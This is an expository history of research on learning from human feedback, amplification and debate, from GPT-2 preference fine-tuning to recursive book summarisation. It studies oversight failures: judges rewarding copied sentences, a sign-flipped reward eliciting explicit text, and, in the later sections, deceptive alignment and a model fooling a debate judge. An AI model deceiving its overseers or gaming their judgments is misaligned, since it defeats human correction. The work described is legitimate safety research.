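In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that in mid-2017 Alec Radford, later the first author of the GPT paper, helped him build a prototype that trained LSTMs, an older type of language model, on human feedback. The results didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano still planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and to build a first amplification prototype with language models around the end of that year. Both estimates were about 2.5 times too optimistic.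 The 2018 papers therefore used toy tasks partly because the language versions weren't ready.

### Why the researchers turned to language

Irving gave his reasons in an interview with Filan (2022), *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. He, Christiano and Amodei had been studying safety methods through thought experiments and toy mathematical models. They wanted to try methods in which people and machines talk through a problem, and only experiments in language could show how such methods worked in practice.

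He also had a practical reason. He thinks aligning any system will require language, so a researcher has to work on language as well as the system's own domain. If that domain is also language, there is less to build.

According to Christiano, most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it later. Amplification and debate both depend on such judgments. He therefore wanted to get the basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), working first.

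Amodei, who was Christiano's manager, persuaded him to use real human feedback in the 2017 experiments instead of simulating it. Irving joined OpenAI that summer, and Christiano says Irving was even more convinced that language models were the most important place to study these methods. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models.

Both accounts date from years later, but they match what the team wrote at the time. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls language "a necessary ingredient" for amplification and debate, because the two methods depend on the reasoning behind people's preferences.

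### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on human preferences

Irving's team published its first results in September 2019, in the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. They started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights and trained it in three steps:

1. GPT-2 writes four continuations of a piece of text, x, and a person picks the best one.
2. A copy of GPT-2 becomes the reward model. It gets a new final layer with random weights, which gives each continuation y a score, r(x, y). Training adjusts the scores to predict people's choices, with the probability of choosing option b set at e^r(x, y_b) divided by the sum of e^r(x, y_i) over all four options. If one option scores 1 and the others score 0, its probability is about 48%.
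3. Another copy, π, learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where ρ is the original GPT-2.

The second term is a KL penalty, taken in the same direction as the one that made the block-stacking robot fail on purpose. Here it stops the model from drifting into text that the reward model wasn't trained on and can't score sensibly. It also keeps the writing coherent in the style experiments, where people judged only the style.

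Those experiments needed little human data. After training on 5,000 human choices, people preferred the model's continuations to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time when the goal was positive writing, and 86% of the time when it was vivid description. Training on 20,000 choices made no clear difference. So few choices couldn't have taught English to a network with random weights, but GPT-2 could already write English, so the training only had to steer it toward the kind of writing people wanted.

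Summaries were harder. With 60,000 choices per dataset, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. It did this 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. It was fairly good at choosing what to copy: it began 28% of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% when the post opened with something like "hi" or "okay".

Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model and found that the trained model's were accurate in 26 cases on one dataset and 29 on the other, compared with 6 on each for the original GPT-2. But the human judges also preferred the copied sentences to human-written summaries, 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers disagreed with this preference and suspected that some judges were checking for copying as a quick way to ensure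 accuracy.

This experiment kept only two parts of the 2018 designs: the learned judge from the debate proposal and reinforcement learning against that judge. The model had no opponent, and nobody split questions into smaller ones. The human judges could read each text themselves and had no help from copies of the model. Ziegler and colleagues called the work a step towards amplification and debate, but thought language models were unlikely to be ready for either in full generality.

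### Summarising whole books with GPT-3

Two years later, another OpenAI team returned to splitting a task into smaller ones. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion weights to summarise novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, while the novels in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words.

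A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins the summaries, cuts the result into new passages for the model to summarise, and repeats the process until a single summary remains. If each round shortens the text to an eighth, 100,000 words become 12,500, then about 1,600, then about 200. The model also reads its summaries of the text just before each passage so that later passages make sense.

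People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model was trained using a reward model fitted to these comparisons. For the higher levels, people read only the model's summaries of the level below. These summaries helped them in the way that copies of X were supposed to help H.

A person took over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, in total more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took. In the time the team spent collecting about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, people could have read and summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

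To test the model, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read and summarised each book, then rated the model's summaries and each other's out of 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. People's summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average the model's were still significantly worse. They often read like lists of events, they mixed up characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out that he became president.

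The team also measured how much better rewards work than imitation, which had been a matter of opinion in 2018. On single passages, a model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. So rewards helped most once imitation had made the model reasonably good, roughly the order Christiano had expected. Comparisons were also over three times as fast to collect.

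Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. A program splits the task in place of H, and people teach the model how to combine the pieces. There is no H', because no model has to predict what the program will do, and the model being trained writes the combined summary.

The finished system also still works through every passage, instead of distilling the whole process into a model that answers in one step, like the X of 2018. A model that went straight from book to summary would have needed to read the entire book at once, and it wouldn't have saved much computation, because summarising the original passages takes most of it.

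Errors accumulated much as they could with permutations. The full-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single level. Training on the whole tree of summaries was no better than training on its first branch, which was usually 10 to 13 passages and one summary combining them. The last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before, and the team couldn't explain why.

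### The components one by one

| Component | Assumption in 2018 | Replacement | Early example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | Agents begin with random weights | Agents begin as a model that predicts text | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Demonstrations as the source of ability | X learns its skills from what H and the group show it | Demonstrations and judgments direct skills the model already has | Ziegler and colleagues for judgments, Wu and colleagues for demonstrations |
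| Human predictor, H' | A separate model learns from scratch how H splits questions and combines answers | A pretrained model learns to split questions, or a program does it | Ought's GPT-2 experiments, Wu and colleagues |
| Learned judge | A reward model learns from people's verdicts | A pretrained model with a new final layer learns from them | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Toy vocabulary | Questions use 10 to 30 symbols | Questions use ordinary text, with 50,257 possible tokens for GPT-2 | Ziegler and colleagues |

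With a random start, neither the debaters nor X could produce anything useful early in training. Starting from a pretrained model solved this problem. Its first attempts may be poor, but some are better than others, so a person's judgment of them is already informative. Later debate experiments also started from pretrained models, including the 2024 ones that trained Llama 3 by self-play.

Demonstrations still matter, but their role is different. For example, Wu and colleagues added a question to each step of their summarising procedure and told the model to answer it if it could. They had trained the model only to write summaries. In a small test, its output correctly answered 29 of 100 questions about books and films, compared with 10 for its ordinary summaries. The demonstrations included no questions, so they can't have taught the model to answer them.

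Pretraining replaced the human predictor less completely than any other component. Christiano and colleagues had foreseen one way to do without it, in which H might hand over even the job of finding a useful subquestion once X was very sophisticated. Wu's team described a general version of their procedure in which a model decides whether to split a task or answer it, and noted that a model could learn both jobs. In their experiments, though, the model learned only to answer. In Ought's experiments, GPT-2 did learn to split questions, but not very well. The programs that Reppert and his co-authors built in 2023 still relied on people to design the steps.

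Pretraining meant that the learned judge no longer had to learn language from human verdicts. Ziegler and colleagues started their judge, a reward model, from GPT-2 because it had to understand language. They also tried using one network as both judge and writer, hoping that training it to write would improve its judging. This failed because the judge had at most 60,000 human choices to learn from, while the writer trained on two million attempts. The judge still had to learn preferences from people, including their preference for copied sentences.

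Moving from toy symbols to ordinary text let researchers ask about novels instead of permutations, but models could still read only a limited amount at once. In 2018, the agent X could read the whole context, while the expert H couldn't. GPT-3 couldn't read a whole book either, so both the model and the people judging it worked from fragments.

### What pretraining left unsolved

A model that predicts text well can write a good summary or a bad one, so it still needs a training signal that favors the good one. In the 2019 experiments, people could read everything they judged and still rewarded something the researchers hadn't wanted. In the 2021 experiments, people could check the final summaries by spending 12 hours on each book. Neither team tried a task too large for anyone to check this way, such as comparing two transit systems. Pretraining gives a model more knowledge to use on such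 a task, but the overseer still needs a way to judge whether the model has used it well.

Finding helpful ways to split a task is also still difficult. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. Summarizing a book in parts can also lose an early detail that seems trivial but matters later in a mystery, or resentment that builds slowly without any one event important enough for a chapter summary.

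Better splits would depend on the text. If a character turns up in chapter two and isn't in the summary of chapter one, the model could ask a copy that has read chapter one who the character is. This is closer to what H was supposed to do. Wu and colleagues considered letting people refer back to the book and use the model as a helper, but GPT-3's short context made this hard. A commenter on Christiano's 2023 post had expected debate and decomposition to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but later thought this estimate was off by about two orders of magnitude.

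Progress on debate was also slow. In July 2022, four years after the proposal, Irving told Filan that he still hadn't built the full system, with long debates over many rounds. He had changed his mind about the design, and now thought it obvious that the judge must be able to ask questions during the debate and say what they think so far, in case they have misunderstood.

The third unsolved problem is keeping distillation from adding unwanted behaviour. The book experiments avoided the hardest form of this problem by never distilling the whole procedure, but a small version appeared anyway. At one point, reinforcement learning gave the model a strong tendency to begin summaries with a character's name and the word "reflects". The team therefore started each new round of reinforcement learning from a model trained on demonstrations instead of from the previous round's result, which works when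 the unwanted behaviour is easy to see.

### Knowledge and habits the overseer didn't choose

Pretraining also weakened an argument for why amplification should be safe. The argument, in outline, has three steps:

1. The first agent learns only by copying H, so it is about as trustworthy as H.
2. A group made up of H and trustworthy copies is trustworthy too.
3. If distillation copies the group without adding anything harmful, the next agent is also trustworthy, and the process can repeat.

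This argument always described an ideal, since a network with random weights can learn H's answers and still behave unexpectedly on new questions. But such a network starts without opinions, facts or a writing style, so any information it has about the world must come from its training with H.

A pretrained model starts with a lot of information that H never showed it. In the salt and sugar example, it could supply both solubility figures, but H wouldn't know whether they came from a chemistry textbook or an error on a website.

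The book experiments show how strong this outside knowledge can be, and part of the model's apparent understanding of a book may come from memory. When the researchers renamed many characters in a version of *Harry Potter*, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters who appear only in the later books. Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-3 questions from a standard test about books and films without giving it the texts or any summaries. It beat the best published results on all but one measure, where it came extremely close.

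A person giving feedback by comparing summaries of a passage can see that a character isn't in the passage. At higher levels, the person sees only earlier summaries, so a character wrongly added in a lowest-level summary looks like part of the story.

Good answers need outside knowledge, so it can't simply be forbidden. Irving told Filan that his group had chosen summaries partly because the article seemed to contain everything needed, but later learned that it didn't. A good summary may explain a technical term the article leaves undefined, or convert an amount of money into another currency.

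Habits carry over as well as facts, and the mathematics of fine-tuning shows why. If training succeeds perfectly, the model that maximises Ziegler's reward R is

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

The relative probability of two answers is therefore

π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) = (ρ(y₁|x) / ρ(y₂|x)) · e^((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β).

With β = 0.1, the value used for news summaries, scoring half a point more than another answer multiplies an answer's probability relative to the other by e⁵, or about 148. If the two get equal scores, the last factor is 1 and their relative probability stays what it was in the original model, which learned it from its training text. So if GPT-2 is ten times as likely to write a summary with a plausible invented detail as one without it, and the judge can't tell them apart, the perfectly trained model will also be ten times as likely to write the one with the invented detail.

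An accident during the 2019 experiments shows that a model can also learn unwanted abilities from its pretraining text. While GPT-2 was learning to write positive text, a bug reversed the sign of the reward and also changed the KL penalty in a way that kept the writing fluent. People had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. GPT-2 could already write explicit text, so the reversed reward only had to elicit it. A random network with a reversed reward would probably have produced gibberish.

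People wrote most of the text that pretrained models learned from, so these models at least imitate people, and Cohen and Hutter's argument that human imitators wouldn't seize power partly applies to them. They can also interpret instructions that a randomly initialized network would have to learn by trial and error. But they imitate millions of authors, including dishonest ones, as well as fictional villains. The original argument relied on the overseer trusting H, whom the designers could choose, but nobody chose these authors individually.

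The more the safety case depended on the first step, the more this matters. Christiano's plans for informed oversight and reliability required the overseer to find out what X knows and where it might behave badly. They did not require X to start without any knowledge, but pretraining makes the overseer's task harder because there is more to find.

Keeping the tree of summaries helps a little. Wu and colleagues point out that a person can trace an isolated fact in the final summary back to its source passage. If no passage contains it, the model must have brought it in from elsewhere or made it up. Distilling the tree into one step would save time but lose this check. In related work, Irving's group at DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to support its answers with quotations. Irving saw this as useful for debate, because an argument has to end in facts that a person can check, and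 common knowledge alone can settle few interesting questions.

Another response is to search for bad behaviour directly. Irving described an experiment in which one language model generates about a million questions for another, and a classifier flags answers that look harmful or false, which people can then check. The classifier can raise many false alarms as long as it misses few real problems. This method can test far more situations than people could think of. But it can't find kinds of failure that the classifier doesn't detect, so it doesn't address the case that worried Yudkowsky, in which the overseer can't see the harm.

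The fake judge's comments in Google DeepMind's 2026 debate experiments showed that knowledge of text can also work against the judge. A network that had to discover written English from scratch would have been very unlikely to find that trick.

Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is. The most worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a hidden agent behaves well only during training. Christiano considered it "a completely open empirical question" how likely this is if developers take simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made it plausible but couldn't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.

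Irving separated two questions when he spoke to Filan. The first is whether models will play an explanation game like debate as intended, or ignore it and deceive people. The second is how to make the game work well if they do play it. He mostly worked on the second and assumed an answer to the first. Pretraining has helped a great deal with the second, since models can now argue in English. But models also have habits that nobody chose, and these matter for the first question.

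Four years later, Irving had still not seen a convincing answer. 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* summarises an interview he gave in June 2026, after cofounding Resolution, a research organisation working on superintelligence alignment. He thought a combination of approaches could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that it would. He also expected a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Text written by people contains no examples of how such a model would behave, so staying close to a pretrained model would offer less protection after that shift.
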